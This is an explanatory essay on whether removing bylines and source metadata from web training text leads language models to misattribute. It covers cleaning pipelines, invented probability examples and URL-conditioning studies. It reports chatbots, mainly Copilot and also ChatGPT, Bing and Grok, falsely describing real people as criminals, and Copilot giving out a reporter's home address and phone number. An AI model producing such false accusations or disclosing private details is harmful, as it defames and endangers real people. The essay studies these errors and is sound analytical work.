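# Does removing authorship and source information from training text cause language models to misattribute?

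## How training text loses its author and source, and what errors could follow

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building one, software adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts a very large body of text well. Most of this text comes from the web, and much of its provenance, the record of where it came from, is lost before training begins. For example, the provenance of an article on a newspaper's website includes its byline (the line that names its writer), its publication, its date, and its position on the site, which marks it as a court report or an opinion column.

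The loss of author and source information matters if it leads models to misattribute, which means tying a statement, act or trait to the wrong person or source. Microsoft's chatbot Copilot made this kind of error when it described a journalist who covered court cases as a criminal. Nobody appears to have tested the effect directly by training one model on articles with bylines and another on the same articles without them, then counting how often each confuses writers with the people they write about. The available evidence is indirect, starting with what cleaning software does to a page.

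For names, losing part of the provenance is more dangerous than losing all of it. Suppose the software keeps a journalist's name a few lines from an account of a crime but removes whatever marked it as the writer's name. The training text then links the name to the crime, and a model can misread that link. If the software instead deletes the name from every page that carries it, the text gives the model nothing to link to the journalist. The model may still invent something when a user asks about the name, but it cannot have misread an article in which the name never appeared.

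### From web page to training sequence

In an invented example, the *Harbour Gazette* publishes a court report by Jane Doe on 14 March 2019 about Peter Roe, a dock foreman who assaulted a colleague. Common Crawl, a public archive that has copied websites since 2007, copies the page and offers both its full code and a text version without the code.

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, built a widely used training set, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus or C4, from the ready-made text of April 2019. That text was full of menus, error messages and duplicates, so they wrote rules to clean it. Two of the rules work line by line. One kept only lines that "ended in a terminal punctuation mark", meaning a period, exclamation mark, question mark or end quotation mark. The other kept only lines of at least three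 words. Applied to some of the lines on Doe's page, the rules give this result:

| Line on the page | At least three words | Ends in sentence punctuation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Harbour Gazette | yes | no | deleted |
| Court jails dock foreman for assault | yes | no | deleted |
| By Jane Doe | yes | no | deleted |
| 14 March 2019 | yes | no | deleted |
| Peter Roe struck a colleague twice during a night shift, the court heard. | yes | yes | kept |
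| Jane Doe has covered the county courts since 2004. | yes | yes | kept |

The punctuation rule deletes "By Jane Doe", which has exactly three words and so passes the length rule. It also deletes the headline, the date and the newspaper's name. But many newspapers print a short note about the writer at the foot of an article, and a note in full sentences survives. The cleaned page is then an account of an assault followed by a sentence about Jane Doe, and a reader could infer that she is the reporter only from the word "covered". Raffel and colleagues caused this partial loss, described above, by accident while trying to remove menus.

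The page's web address is separated from the text in a different way, by being stored in its own field. AllenAI's *Dataset Card for C4*, which documents a public copy of the corpus, lists three fields for each record: the address, the text and a timestamp. There is no field for an author. The sample record on the card is a notice for a barbecue class in Missoula. Its timestamp is 25 April 2019, but the notice invites readers for "Thursday, September 22nd", a date that fell on a Sunday in 2019 and had last fallen on a Thursday in 2016. The timestamp evidently records when the crawler copied the page, which may be years after someone wrote it.

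Ordinary training code reads the text field and ignores the other two. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) point out in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* that most public training sets come from Common Crawl and so have the web addresses available, while models "process all content as equivalent samples". Software then splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and packs documents into sequences of fixed length, which can separate later parts of an article from its opening.

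### What newer pipelines keep

C4's punctuation rule is now largely out of use. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, tested C4's filters one at a time while building FineWeb, a training set of 15 trillion tokens. The punctuation rule gave the largest single gain on one benchmark, HellaSwag, but it removed around 30% of all tokens, so they left it out and adopted the others. They replaced it with filters that keep or drop whole documents. These drop a page if, for instance, no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, or at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. An ordinary news article passes both tests, so these filters keep its byline along with the rest of the text.

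That helps only if the byline reaches the filters. Newer pipelines mostly start from the page's full code and first run an extractor, a program that separates the main content from menus and advertisements. FineWeb uses an extractor called trafilatura, Nemotron-CC uses jusText, and DCLM uses resiliparse (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond a Single Extractor*). jusText cuts a page into blocks and classifies each by its length, its share of links and its share of very common words. A byline is short, often links to the writer's other articles, and has hardly any common words, so it is the kind of block this test would discard.

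Trafilatura can extract an author's name and a date, but it stores them separately from the text. According to its *Python usage* page, the default output is plain text without metadata unless the user requests it. The page also describes a "precision" setting that discards sections with many links. Hugging Face, which built FineWeb, reports in its write-up that it used this setting when it compared trafilatura with the ready-made text. *FineWeb2* (2025) also uses trafilatura for text in other languages. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports that resiliparse and trafilatura led to similar benchmark scores, and that DCLM uses resiliparse because it runs eight times faster.

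These comparisons measure speed, benchmark scores and the quantity of usable text. They do not count surviving bylines, so the share of signed articles that keep their signature in FineWeb or DCLM is unknown. Li and colleagues do show that the choice of extractor greatly affects which pages survive. They ran the same crawl through all three extractors and then through DCLM's filters, and 61% of the pages that survived did so with only one extractor. Whether a single line such as a byline survives probably depends on the extractor at least as much.

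Extractors built on language models follow no common policy either. The parser in *AICC* (2025) deletes all "header" and "aside" elements from a page's code before a model classifies the rest, which also removes any byline inside them. One of several baseline prompts in *Semantic Outlier Removal with Embedding Models and LLMs* (2025) instructs the model to leave out author names, author bios, blog names and date stamps.

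*ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to both extract and clean text. By contrast, the instructions for one of its teacher models list author bylines as "signal" to keep, along with bibliographies and quoted reviews. However, a different teacher extracts the main content first, so the second teacher can't keep a byline that the first has dropped. In one worked example, a monthly post about house prices in Moncton, the trained model deletes the site's description of itself and the line containing the date. It keeps the sentence "I've chosen to focus on the single family home category", but the printed result doesn't include the writer's name.

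Adding the names back afterwards is difficult. *Author Unknown* (2024) compares six tools for extracting authors from online news against a set of hand-coded articles. Trafilatura was one of the two most consistent, but every tool's results varied greatly between languages.

If a journalist has several hundred articles online, some copies in the training text will probably have the byline, some will have lost it, and others will include the name only in a note at the foot of the page or in a list of related stories.

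### Four losses

It helps to keep apart the things that a page can lose, because they do different damage.

In the simplest case, the text loses its writer's name. If Doe's name is removed from an article Doe wrote about Roe, a model can learn about Roe from it but nothing about Doe.

Text extraction can keep a writer's name but lose the sign that it is the writer's. That sign may be the word "by", a position under the headline, a different typeface or a tag in the code. All of these except the word "by" are layout, which extraction tends to damage. Yu and colleagues show an aircraft table whose column headings ran together during extraction as "Country of originFirst flightNo. built". The same can happen to a name beside a photograph or above a first paragraph. If "Jane Doe" ends up directly in front of "Peter Roe struck a colleague", it no longer looks like a byline.

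Genre is the kind of text something is, such as a report, satire, fiction, testimony or an advertisement. Web collections mix more genres than their users tend to assume. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found a significant amount of text from patents and US military websites in C4. Gao and colleagues give a smaller example. The web holds both the joke that "Tim doesn't cook anymore" and biographies of Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, and readers interpret them differently because they can see which is the joke.

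A reader can use the publication and date to judge how far to trust a claim and whether it may be out of date. The publication is the easiest to restore, since the web address is usually in the same record as the text. If a filter has deleted the byline, recovering it requires going back to the original crawl.

### Three errors

The misattribution that matters most to a journalist is narrator–subject confusion, in which a model attributes the acts or traits of the people in a text to its writer, or the reverse. A model that calls Jane Doe a violent dock foreman has made this error. The second loss described above, in which the name remains but its role is lost, would contribute to this error. Deleting the name as well would remove that cause.

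A model can also tie a claim to the wrong source. It might credit the *Harbour Gazette*'s report to a national newspaper, or cite Doe for something that another reporter wrote. The missing name and publication cause this error directly, because a model that was trained on the claim but never shown its source can only guess when a user asks where the claim comes from.

Attribution loss occurs when a model repeats a claim as fact without saying whose claim it was. Suppose Roe told the court that his colleague had threatened him, and a model later states that the colleague threatened Roe. A missing byline does little to explain this error, because "Roe told the court" is part of the sentence and remains after cleaning. However, C4's punctuation rule could cause the error in one common layout. When a site puts a quotation on one line and the speaker's name on the next, the rule keeps the quotation,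 because it ends in a quotation mark, but deletes the name.

All three errors can happen even when training text keeps its author and source information. People misread signed articles, and a model may drop "Roe told the court" because a summary is shorter without it. So an error in a model's answer is weak evidence on its own that cleaning caused it.

### What a missing label does to prediction

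In pretraining the model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and training raises the probability of the token that does. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text x:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Every text comes from some source s, which may be a website, a writer or a genre. If the source does not appear in the training text, the model fits an average over all sources, each weighted by how common it is:

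p(x) = Σₛ p(s) p(x | s)

If each document carries a source label, the model can fit p(x | s) instead, the probability of the text given where it came from. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, show what the difference looks like on the page. Their labelled news articles begin with the web address, the country and the continent, followed by the title and the article, while the unlabelled copies begin at the title. (Neither version has a field for the author.) A model trained on unlabelled text has to work out the source from the words, and Bayes' rule gives the correct odds:

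p(s | x) = p(s) p(x | s) / p(x)

Consider the sentence "I hit him twice and left him lying in the yard." Suppose a collection consists of novels and court transcripts only, with 90% of its sentences from novels and 10% from transcripts. Suppose also that this sentence turns up twice per million sentences in novels and twelve times per million in transcripts. All of these numbers are invented. Across the whole collection its frequency is

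0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3 per million,

and 1.2 of those 3 come from transcripts. So the probability that the sentence is testimony is 0.4, and the probability that it is fiction is 0.6.

Suppose the model now has to predict the next line. In half of the transcripts, that line is a lawyer's question, which begins with "Q.", but in novels this happens only once in a thousand cases. The right prediction for "Q." is therefore 0.5 with the label "transcript" and 0.001 with the label "novel". Without a label it is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.001, or about 0.2, which is too low for every transcript and far too high for every novel. Once "Q." has appeared, the probability that the text is a transcript rises from 0.4 to 0.997, so this one cue tells the model almost as much as the label would.

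The source also determines who "I" refers to. In a novel, "I" is an invented narrator, so the author named on the cover did not hit anyone. In a transcript, "I" is a witness or a defendant, not the stenographer whose name is on the certificate at the end. In a newspaper column, "I" would be the columnist. A model that gets the source wrong can therefore attribute the blows to the wrong person even if it understands every word of the sentence.

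Training without labels is not faulty in itself, since a perfect learner would arrive at exactly these odds and be unsure only where the text is ambiguous. But cleaning removes both s and parts of x from which a model could have recovered s, such as title pages, section names and bylines. This makes s harder to infer on the pages that have no label. A bare question about a person provides even less evidence, since it contains little besides a name.

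## The court reporter whom Copilot described as a criminal

In 2024 the German journalist Martin Bernklau, who writes about culture on his blog, typed "Martin Bernklau, Tübingen" into Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to see how his articles were doing online. Copilot replied that he was a criminal. Bernklau had spent decades covering trials at the court in Tübingen for newspapers.

An English transcript of a German television report, hosted by the video platform alugha, includes several of Copilot's answers about Bernklau. In one, Copilot described him as a "54-year-old man" from Tübingen charged with abusing children and wards. In another, it called him a 37-year-old drug addict from Rastatt with a criminal record, an escapee and a hostage-taker. heise's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* quotes an answer claiming that the supposed abuser had confessed in court and was "ashamed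 and remorseful". The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* reports that Copilot also described him as a dishonest undertaker who exploited grieving women. When Bernklau asked whether he was really a convicted father, Copilot confirmed that he was a father and called it unfortunate that someone with such a criminal past had a family. It also gave his address, his telephone number and directions to his home.

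According to heise, the abuser, the escapee and the swindler of widows were all defendants in cases that Bernklau had reported on. Copilot attributed their crimes to the man who wrote about them, a clear case of narrator–subject confusion.

Neither the television report nor heise's article lists the sources that Copilot cited for these answers. A reporter for The Decoder later asked Copilot who Bernklau was, and by then it correctly described the scandal, based on coverage by the broadcaster SWR. But it also linked to YouTube videos of the opening of a Hitler museum, the Nuremberg trials and the footballer Per Mertesacker singing the national anthem. Only the fourth video came from Bernklau. So even a complete list of the links in the earlier answers might not show which text Copilot had used.

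### What Microsoft and the authorities did

Bernklau filed a criminal complaint. The public prosecutor's office in Tübingen declined to press charges because no real person was the author of the accusations. Bernklau also turned to the data protection authorities, and an official at the Bavarian state office contacted Microsoft. The false answers disappeared, then returned after three days. Futurism quotes Bernklau as saying that Microsoft later seemed to have blocked his name completely, though things had been changing "daily, even hourly" for three months.

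By September 2024 Microsoft had set up an automatic response explaining that Bernklau was not guilty of any of the accusations, according to Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024). When the television reporters asked the company for comment, it referred them to its terms of use, which disclaim liability for Copilot's answers. Bernklau hired a lawyer. In May 2026, *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (Ibrahim, 2026) reported that Bernklau had retired and that his attempt at legal action had initially failed.

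None of these repairs shows what caused the error. As heise explains, a company can't simply correct one fact about one person inside a language model. It can filter the model's output, but the filter then affects all output about that person, including true statements.

### Why the reporter became the defendant

Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University who wrote the Nieman Lab article, gave the best-known explanation. A language model learns which words tend to appear together. Bernklau wrote about abuse, violence and fraud for years, so his name is most strongly associated with words for those crimes. Thorne presumes that Bernklau's articles were in the training text, whose exact contents are not public.

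Co-occurrence of this kind would explain why Copilot's answers about Bernklau were about crime, but not why they described him as the defendant. A model that had learned only to associate his name with the word "abuse" could just as well have produced "Bernklau reported on the abuse trial". Judges and lawyers appear near crimes even more regularly than reporters do. The heise article warns that the same error could affect them, but nobody seems to have counted how often it does.

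A byline no longer recognizable as one would supply the missing step. Keeping the word "by" may not be enough, because its meaning depends on the line break before it. If a newspaper prints "By Jane Doe" on the line below the headline "Colleague struck twice on night shift", an extractor that joins the lines produces "Colleague struck twice on night shift By Jane Doe", which reads as if Doe struck the colleague. The German "von" can likewise introduce either the author of a text or the person who committed an act. Whether this happened to Bernklau's articles is unknown, since Microsoft has not released the copies that its systems read.

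German reporting customs could make the mistake easier. If a court report leaves the defendant unnamed, the reporter's may be the only full name on the page. Under guideline 8.1 of the German press council's code, Deutscher Presserat's *Publizistische Grundsätze (Pressekodex)* (2025), newspapers should name a suspect or offender only if the public's legitimate interest outweighs that person's interest in protection. It can do so when the crime is exceptionally serious, the defendant is prominent or the police are searching for someone. Newspapers should not identify defendants when there are concrete signs that they were not criminally responsible, which is relevant to a report about a psychiatric patient. Gips (2026), a lawyer's presentation on reporting about suspects, describes a similar rule in constitutional case law, under which full identification requires an additional public interest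 of its own.

The code also protects victims, children, relatives and, as a rule, witnesses. But it generally lets newspapers name judges, prosecutors, lawyers and expert witnesses, so the reporter's name will not always be the only one in an article. The other names usually come with a role in the same sentence, as in "Judge Schmidt asked the defendant", while the reporter's name appears without one. Most of Bernklau's court reporting also predates the 2025 version of the code, and a proper test would require the articles.

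Copilot's wording fits this explanation well. A German newspaper would refer to a defendant it can't name as "a 54-year-old man from the Calw district", and Copilot's answer has the same form with "named Martin Bernklau" inserted. Its description of the drug addict from Rastatt also includes an age, a place and Bernklau's name. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because a model can also produce an age and a place when it invents a criminal.

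All three explanations could apply to pretraining or to text that Copilot retrieved after Bernklau asked his question. There is more evidence for the second possibility. According to Futurism, Bernklau used a version of Copilot built into Microsoft's search engine Bing. Bernd Korz, alugha's chief executive, said on the television programme that Copilot combines Bing's search results with ChatGPT. When Copilot described the scandal to The Decoder's reporter, it relied on news almost certainly too recent to have been in its pretraining text. The telephone number and the directions also look more like search results than memorised text.

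A German court has documented a comparable error in Google's AI Overviews, which summarise search results. LG München I (2026), a judgment of the Munich Regional Court dated 28 May, concerned searches for a publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overviews confirmed the suspicion and attributed other companies' dubious practices to the publisher. The judges found that none of the linked pages connected the publisher with those companies. The source listed first, a law firm's warning about another business, did not mention the publisher.

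The overview had apparently taken a name from the search and misdeeds from a page about someone else, much as Copilot seems to have done with Bernklau. The judges compared the overview with its sources but did not examine the model, so an association learned in pretraining may also have contributed. They held Google responsible for the overview as Google's own statement, whereas the prosecutors in Tübingen had found no author. However, the Munich case was civil, and the ruling is not final. Connor (2026) reports in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that Google will appeal.

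Most probably, then, Bing found court reports with Bernklau's name on them, and the model, which had to describe Martin Bernklau, attached his name to the unnamed men in the reports. This would not require any error in pretraining. It could still involve a damaged byline, because software also has to turn a web page into text before a chatbot can read it. If the resulting text no longer showed that Bernklau was the reporter, restoring every byline in the pretraining text would not have repaired the page, though it might have made the model better at recognising a reporter's name.

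### Ten articles under three treatments

To see how these explanations differ, suppose Jane Doe signs ten court reports, each about a different crime and a different unnamed defendant. One training set keeps the line "By Jane Doe" in every article, a second shortens it to "Jane Doe", and a third omits it.

Suppose also that when a name appears alone above a crime story, it belongs to the writer in six cases out of ten, to the accused in three, and to someone else, such as the photographer, in one. A reader who considers each article separately and guesses in these proportions will mistake Doe for the accused in three of the ten articles. Suppose that if the word "by" is there, the reader makes this mistake in only one article in a hundred, when the byline has run into the headline. All these numbers are invented.

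| Treatment | Articles containing both Doe's name and a crime | Expected number of articles misread | Can a model learn that Doe wrote them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "By Jane Doe" | 10 | 0.1 | yes |
| "Jane Doe" | 10 | 3 | only by inference |
| Line deleted | 0 | 0 | no |

Doe's name appears with a crime ten times whether or not "by" is kept, but the expected number of misreadings is thirty times higher without it. The two explanations call for different fixes. If co-occurrence alone causes the error, restoring "by" would not help, and the only fix is to delete the name. Thorne draws this conclusion, writing that a permanent fix would require removing Bernklau's name as author of the articles. If the lost role causes the error, restoring "by" would remove most of the risk, and Doe would keep credit for the ten articles.

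Naming the defendants would also help. In "Peter Roe struck a colleague", the attacker already has a name, so a reader has much less reason to give him Doe's name.

The example so far assumes a reader who never compares articles. Ten articles about ten unrelated crimes are normal for a court reporter, but hardly anyone stands trial ten times for unrelated crimes. Leave out the photographer, and the first article alone gives odds of 2 to 1 that Doe is the writer. If each of the other nine articles is ten times as probable for a reporter as for a defendant, the odds rise to

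2 × 10⁹ to 1.

A learner that combined the evidence perfectly would therefore find a prolific court reporter the easiest kind to recognise. The co-occurrence explanation implies instead that every additional article makes the mistake more likely. Bernklau had written about trials for decades and Copilot still described him as a criminal, so it evidently did not combine the evidence from all his work as that learner would. It may have relied on a crude association from pretraining, or it may have read only the few pages that Bing had found, too few to show the pattern.

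### Errors with the documents in view

If a chatbot can misattribute even when given the right document, the error doesn't require source information to be missing from pretraining. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested this kind of reading for newsroom work. They collected 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States. They then asked three tools questions about these 300 documents: ChatGPT running a version of GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google's NotebookLM, which gives citations with its answers.

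The researchers wrote five questions, ranging from one about the main arguments for a ban to one requesting specific testimony with page numbers. They asked each question with 10, 100 and 300 documents loaded. ChatGPT accepted at most 100, so it gave 10 answers while the other tools gave 15 each. One researcher then checked all 40 answers sentence by sentence.

Twelve answers (30%) contained at least one unsupported statement. The rate was 40% for both Gemini (6 of 15 answers) and ChatGPT (4 of 10), and 13% for NotebookLM (2 of 15). The paper's text swaps the Gemini and ChatGPT counts. Hagar and colleagues suggest that NotebookLM's citations kept it closer to the documents. That is plausible, but the sample is small. If NotebookLM and Gemini were equally prone to error, a gap at least this wide would still appear by chance about one time in five.

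For this question, the kind of error matters more than the rate. The tools more often presented opinions as facts than invented people or figures, which they seldom did. For example, a senator's opinion from a hearing became an uncontested statement about TikTok's dangers, and the worries of a person quoted in a news article became the tool's own assertions. Sometimes a tool wrote that something "is seen as" a threat without saying by whom. Hagar and colleagues call this attribution drift, which is the same error described earlier as attribution loss. They did not count it separately from the other errors.

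In these cases the documents identified the speaker, and the tool dropped the name while writing its answer, so a missing byline in pretraining can't explain the omission. Pretraining on text without sources may still give models a general tendency to write without them, but this study could not detect that because it did not compare differently trained models.

The tools also made up provenance, describing an article as "written for a general audience" or a court filing as "intended for legal practitioners" when nothing in the documents supported it. A chatbot's description of its source may therefore not be based on anything it has read.

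The study describes no case in which a tool accused a reporter of something described in the reporter's own article. Its questions were about arguments and court cases, which gave the tools little reason to describe the people who wrote the documents. Bernklau's question consisted of his own name and a town, so Copilot had to work out what kind of person he was.

### Other people named as culprits

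Bernklau's case is most often compared with that of Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire, near Melbourne. Hood had helped to expose a bribery scandal linked to Australia's central bank. Prakash (2023) reports that in 2023 his constituents began telling him that ChatGPT was generating claims that he had gone to prison for bribery. Sands (2023) gives more detail of the false story, in which Hood had pleaded guilty to bribery and corruption after paying off foreign officials. UTS (2024) quotes a vaguer version, that he was "involved in the payment of bribes". Hood's lawyers threatened to sue, and ChatGPT stopped giving the false answer before any case began, according to O'Brien Solicitors.

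Hood's case is better evidence than Bernklau's that a model can confuse people's roles through pretraining alone, because in early 2023 ChatGPT normally answered without searching the web. But Hood was a whistleblower, not a reporter. The body of the news stories named him and described what he had done, so accurate bylines on every article would not have protected him.

The law professor Jonathan Turley had an experience closer to Bernklau's. ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment scandal about him and fake news citations to support it, and he wrote an opinion article about the false accusation. Clayton Utz's *It's not a lie, says generative AI*, drawing on the *Washington Post*, recounts that when someone put the same question to Bing's chatbot, it repeated the accusation and cited Turley's article as proof. Turley was both the writer and the subject of the article, so recognising the byline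 would not have been enough to prevent the error. The chatbot left out that Turley had quoted the accusation to deny it. This is a severe attribution loss, and it happened while the chatbot was using a source it could cite.

Bing made a different mistake about Jeffrey Battle, who calls himself the Aerospace Professor. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, Bing combined his biography with that of a convicted terrorist with almost the same name, joining the two with the word "However". Battle sued Microsoft, and in October 2024 the court sent the dispute to arbitration. A date of birth or a link to the right biography might have kept the two men separate, but a byline would not have.

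ChatGPT connected the American radio host Mark Walters to events in which he played no part. A journalist had asked about a lawsuit between a gun-rights group and Washington state's attorney general, and ChatGPT replied that Walters was accused of embezzling the group's money. Thorne suggests that Walters's show and the group shared so much subject matter that the model had learned to associate them. Because Walters had no role for the model to misread, his is the best example of co-occurrence among these cases. Walters sued OpenAI and lost, in part because he could not prove "actual malice", the fault standard that the court applied, as the law firm Haynes Boone explains. Thorne's article wrongly states that he won.

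Missing information about a text's genre can also lead to a false accusation. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok accused a basketball star of a string of vandalism, and Futurism thinks it had probably taken joke posts literally. Bernklau is the only one of these people whom a chatbot confused with the subjects of his own articles.

### How to find the cause

Bernklau's case shows that a widely used product can make this error about a real reporter and repeat it after an attempted repair. We can't tell from it how common the error is, because the case became news for its shocking answers and nobody recorded how many court reporters Copilot described correctly in the same month.

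Some of the explanations would be easy to test. A researcher could ask a model about many court reporters, first with web search on and then with it off. If the false accusations disappeared without search, the model was probably making the mistake as it read the search results. The researcher could also give the model one article with an unnamed defendant and vary only the byline, or compare German reporters with reporters in countries where newspapers routinely name the accused.

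If a model accused a reporter with search switched off, that would show only that it had learned the false link in pretraining. It wouldn't show whether the model learned the link from copies of the reporter's articles with a byline or from copies without one. Settling that would require directly comparing models trained with and without bylines, which nobody appears to have done.

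## Training with the web address placed before each document

Several research groups have run an experiment close to the missing comparison of training with and without bylines. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with each document's web address in front. An address usually identifies a publication rather than a writer, but it is the easiest source information to restore.

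The method goes back to *CTRL* (2019), in which Keskar, McCann and colleagues put a "control code" in front of each passage of training text. The catalogue *Transformer models* (2023) attributes the model to Salesforce and says a code could specify domain, style, topic and date, among other things. According to *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), CTRL had about 50 codes and 1.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The code for reviews could include a rating, so a user could get a hostile review by typing a low rating. In the notation used earlier, CTRL fits p(x | c), where c is the code, instead of p(x).

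CTRL used labels to control what a model writes. Later researchers asked whether labels also help a model learn. Training with such labels is called metadata conditioning. Some researchers marked reliable text with a special token, and Mukherjee and colleagues added the country of publication, but most of the evidence concerns web addresses.

### How MeCo works

Gao and colleagues call their method MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". Software first adds "URL:" and the site's domain name at the top of each document, with a blank line before the text. A Wikipedia article about Bill Gates gets "URL: en.wikipedia.org". Jane Doe's court report would get "URL: www.harbourgazette.example", as would everything else in the *Harbour Gazette*, whoever wrote it.

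The model then trains on the labelled text, but only its predictions of the document count. Training minimises a quantity called the loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. If c is the label and x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of the document, the loss is

loss = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | c, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The training loss leaves out the tokens of the web address. Gao and colleagues found in preliminary tests that including them slightly lowered benchmark scores. The model is therefore trained to predict text from its source but not to identify the source from the text, which is what it needs to do when a user asks where a claim comes from.

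For the first 90% of training, every document begins with its web address. For the last 10%, called the cooldown, the model trains on text without addresses. This prepares it for normal use, since people don't type a web address before a question.

### A gain of one point

In the main experiment, Gao and colleagues trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens from DCLM. They tested the models on ten benchmarks (sets of questions with known answers), showing five solved examples before each question. The standard model averaged 55.7% and the MeCo model 56.7%. A standard model trained on 240 billion tokens also averaged 56.7%, so the MeCo model matched it with a third less data.

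The gain was uneven. The score on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, rose by 5.2 points, which accounts for just over half of the total improvement. Scores on three benchmarks about common sense, physical tasks and social situations fell by 0.9 to 1.6 points.

Gao and colleagues trained only one model per setting because of the cost. To estimate how much scores vary by chance, they took the standard model at 90% of its training and finished it three times on different text. The average scores were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6. But these three models shared most of their training, so the check doesn't measure how much two models trained separately from the start would differ. The consistency of the results across settings is better evidence. MeCo scored higher in all six comparisons, which covered four model sizes and three training sets, with gains from 0.2 to 1.1 points. If addresses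 made no difference, six wins out of six would happen about once in 64 tries.

The ten benchmarks, like those in the other studies described below, mostly test knowledge and reasoning. None of them measures misattribution, for example by giving the model a signed article and checking whether it can tell who wrote it or who committed the crime. A model could therefore score a point higher on them and still misdescribe Doe as a violent dock foreman.

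The most relevant of the ten benchmarks is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular false beliefs. A model that had learned to discount unreliable websites should do better on it. MeCo raised the 1.6-billion-parameter model's score by 3.3 points, and also raised the score with the other two training sets. At the other three model sizes, however, the score fell by between 0.2 and 1.7 points. The standard model's score also fell during training, from 39.1 to 35.2, while its average across all ten benchmarks rose. Because TruthfulQA scores are this erratic, a gain at one size is weak evidence that web addresses teach a model which sources to trust.

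In a side experiment, Gao and colleagues tested the effect of packing, which can put Doe's report directly after an article about somebody else. Their main experiments prevented the model from using one document to predict the next. When they removed this restriction, the standard model's average fell from 55.7 to 55.0, but the MeCo model's fell only from 56.7 to 56.6. They suggest that the addresses helped the model handle unrelated documents placed next to each other. If so, a label might also help a model distinguish the people in one article from those in the next, though the experiment didn't test this.

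### Leaving out the cooldown and changing the address

A model trained with addresses until the end averaged 50.3, more than five points below the standard model, and its score on CommonsenseQA fell from 64.8 to 37.2. The test questions had no address in front of them, and this model had never been trained on text without one. Mixing the 10% of unlabelled text evenly into the training, instead of saving it for the end, also prevented the drop and gave an average of 56.4. So a developer who restored provenance as a label would have to leave some documents unlabelled.

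The MeCo model still responds to addresses after the cooldown. Gao and colleagues made up a suitable address for each benchmark, such as factquizmaster.com for OpenBookQA, and put it before the questions. This raised the MeCo model's average to 57.2 but hardly affected the standard model. They also tried real addresses, with no solved examples in the prompt. On CommonsenseQA, the MeCo model scored 54.7 with no address, 60.9 with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, and 53.6 with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Wikipedia's address made the model's free writing less toxic.

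The model had evidently learned what kind of text to expect from an address. Since it also responded to addresses that don't exist, it must have picked up cues from the words in them. It learned about genre and quality, two kinds of information that cleaning can remove from a page. This knowledge doesn't include which person mentioned in an article wrote it.

### Random strings worked as well as real addresses

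Gao and colleagues then replaced every domain name with a random string such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", using one string per site. The strings still indicated which pages came from the same site, but no longer identified that site as Wikipedia or a newspaper. The model's average was 56.7, the same as with real addresses.

| Label before each document | Average on ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
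| Ending of the domain name only, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| Domain name for the most common 2% of sites, "unknown" for the rest | 56.3 |
| Short topic written by another language model | 56.6 |
| Domain name | 56.7 |
| Random string for each site | 56.7 |
| Full address | 56.8 |

The average gain therefore came from knowing which documents belong together, not from knowing who published them. The formula p(x | s) explains why this is possible. The source s only has to differ from one site to another, and its name is irrelevant. If h(s) is a different random string for every site, then

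p(x | h(s)) = p(x | s)

A string shared by all pages of the *Harbour Gazette* is enough for a model to learn that this source prints court reports in short paragraphs. Address endings such as "org" do less well because they group unlike sites, such as Wikipedia and a parish newsletter. Topic labels did about as well as full addresses even though another model wrote them from the text alone, so a label can be useful without containing any provenance.

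MeCo's benchmark gain isn't evidence that labels teach authorship, because random strings produced the whole gain and a model can't learn a publisher's name from a random string. Real addresses may still teach a model about publishers, which the benchmarks don't test. The model responded differently to 4chan and Fact Monster, which shows that it learned something from the names. A real address can also supply the author's name, since many personal blogs use it as their domain. Replacing the address with a random string would remove that information, but the average score would not measure the loss.

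Grouping documents could still reduce narrator–subject confusion in another way. In the earlier example of a name standing alone above a crime story, suppose the proportions arise because websites differ in whose name they put there. Of every ten such pages, six come from newspapers, which always give the writer's name, three from police sites, which give the suspect's, and one from a photo agency, which gives the photographer's. A reader who can't tell the sites apart and guesses in these proportions will mistake a newspaper's reporter for the accused three times out of ten. If every site has its own label, even a random one, the reader can learn whose name each site gives and avoid the mistake.

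Placing the web address before each document works only if the name remains after cleaning and the site is consistent. The address adds little if the text already identifies the site. Nobody appears to have tested whether models learn such habits.

### Why two studies of addresses seem to disagree

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (May 2025), Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi compared web addresses with other labels. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They labeled each page with its full address for one model, a score for its educational quality for another, and its topic and format (24 options each) for a third. They left the label empty for 10% of the text throughout training instead of using a cooldown.

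Only the web addresses improved benchmark results. With five solved examples before each question, they raised the average on nine benchmarks from 46.7 to 47.8, and the model needed 60 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 100 billion. The average was 46.6 with quality scores and 46.7 with topics and formats. Combining the address with the quality score gave an average of 46.1, below the 46.7 baseline.

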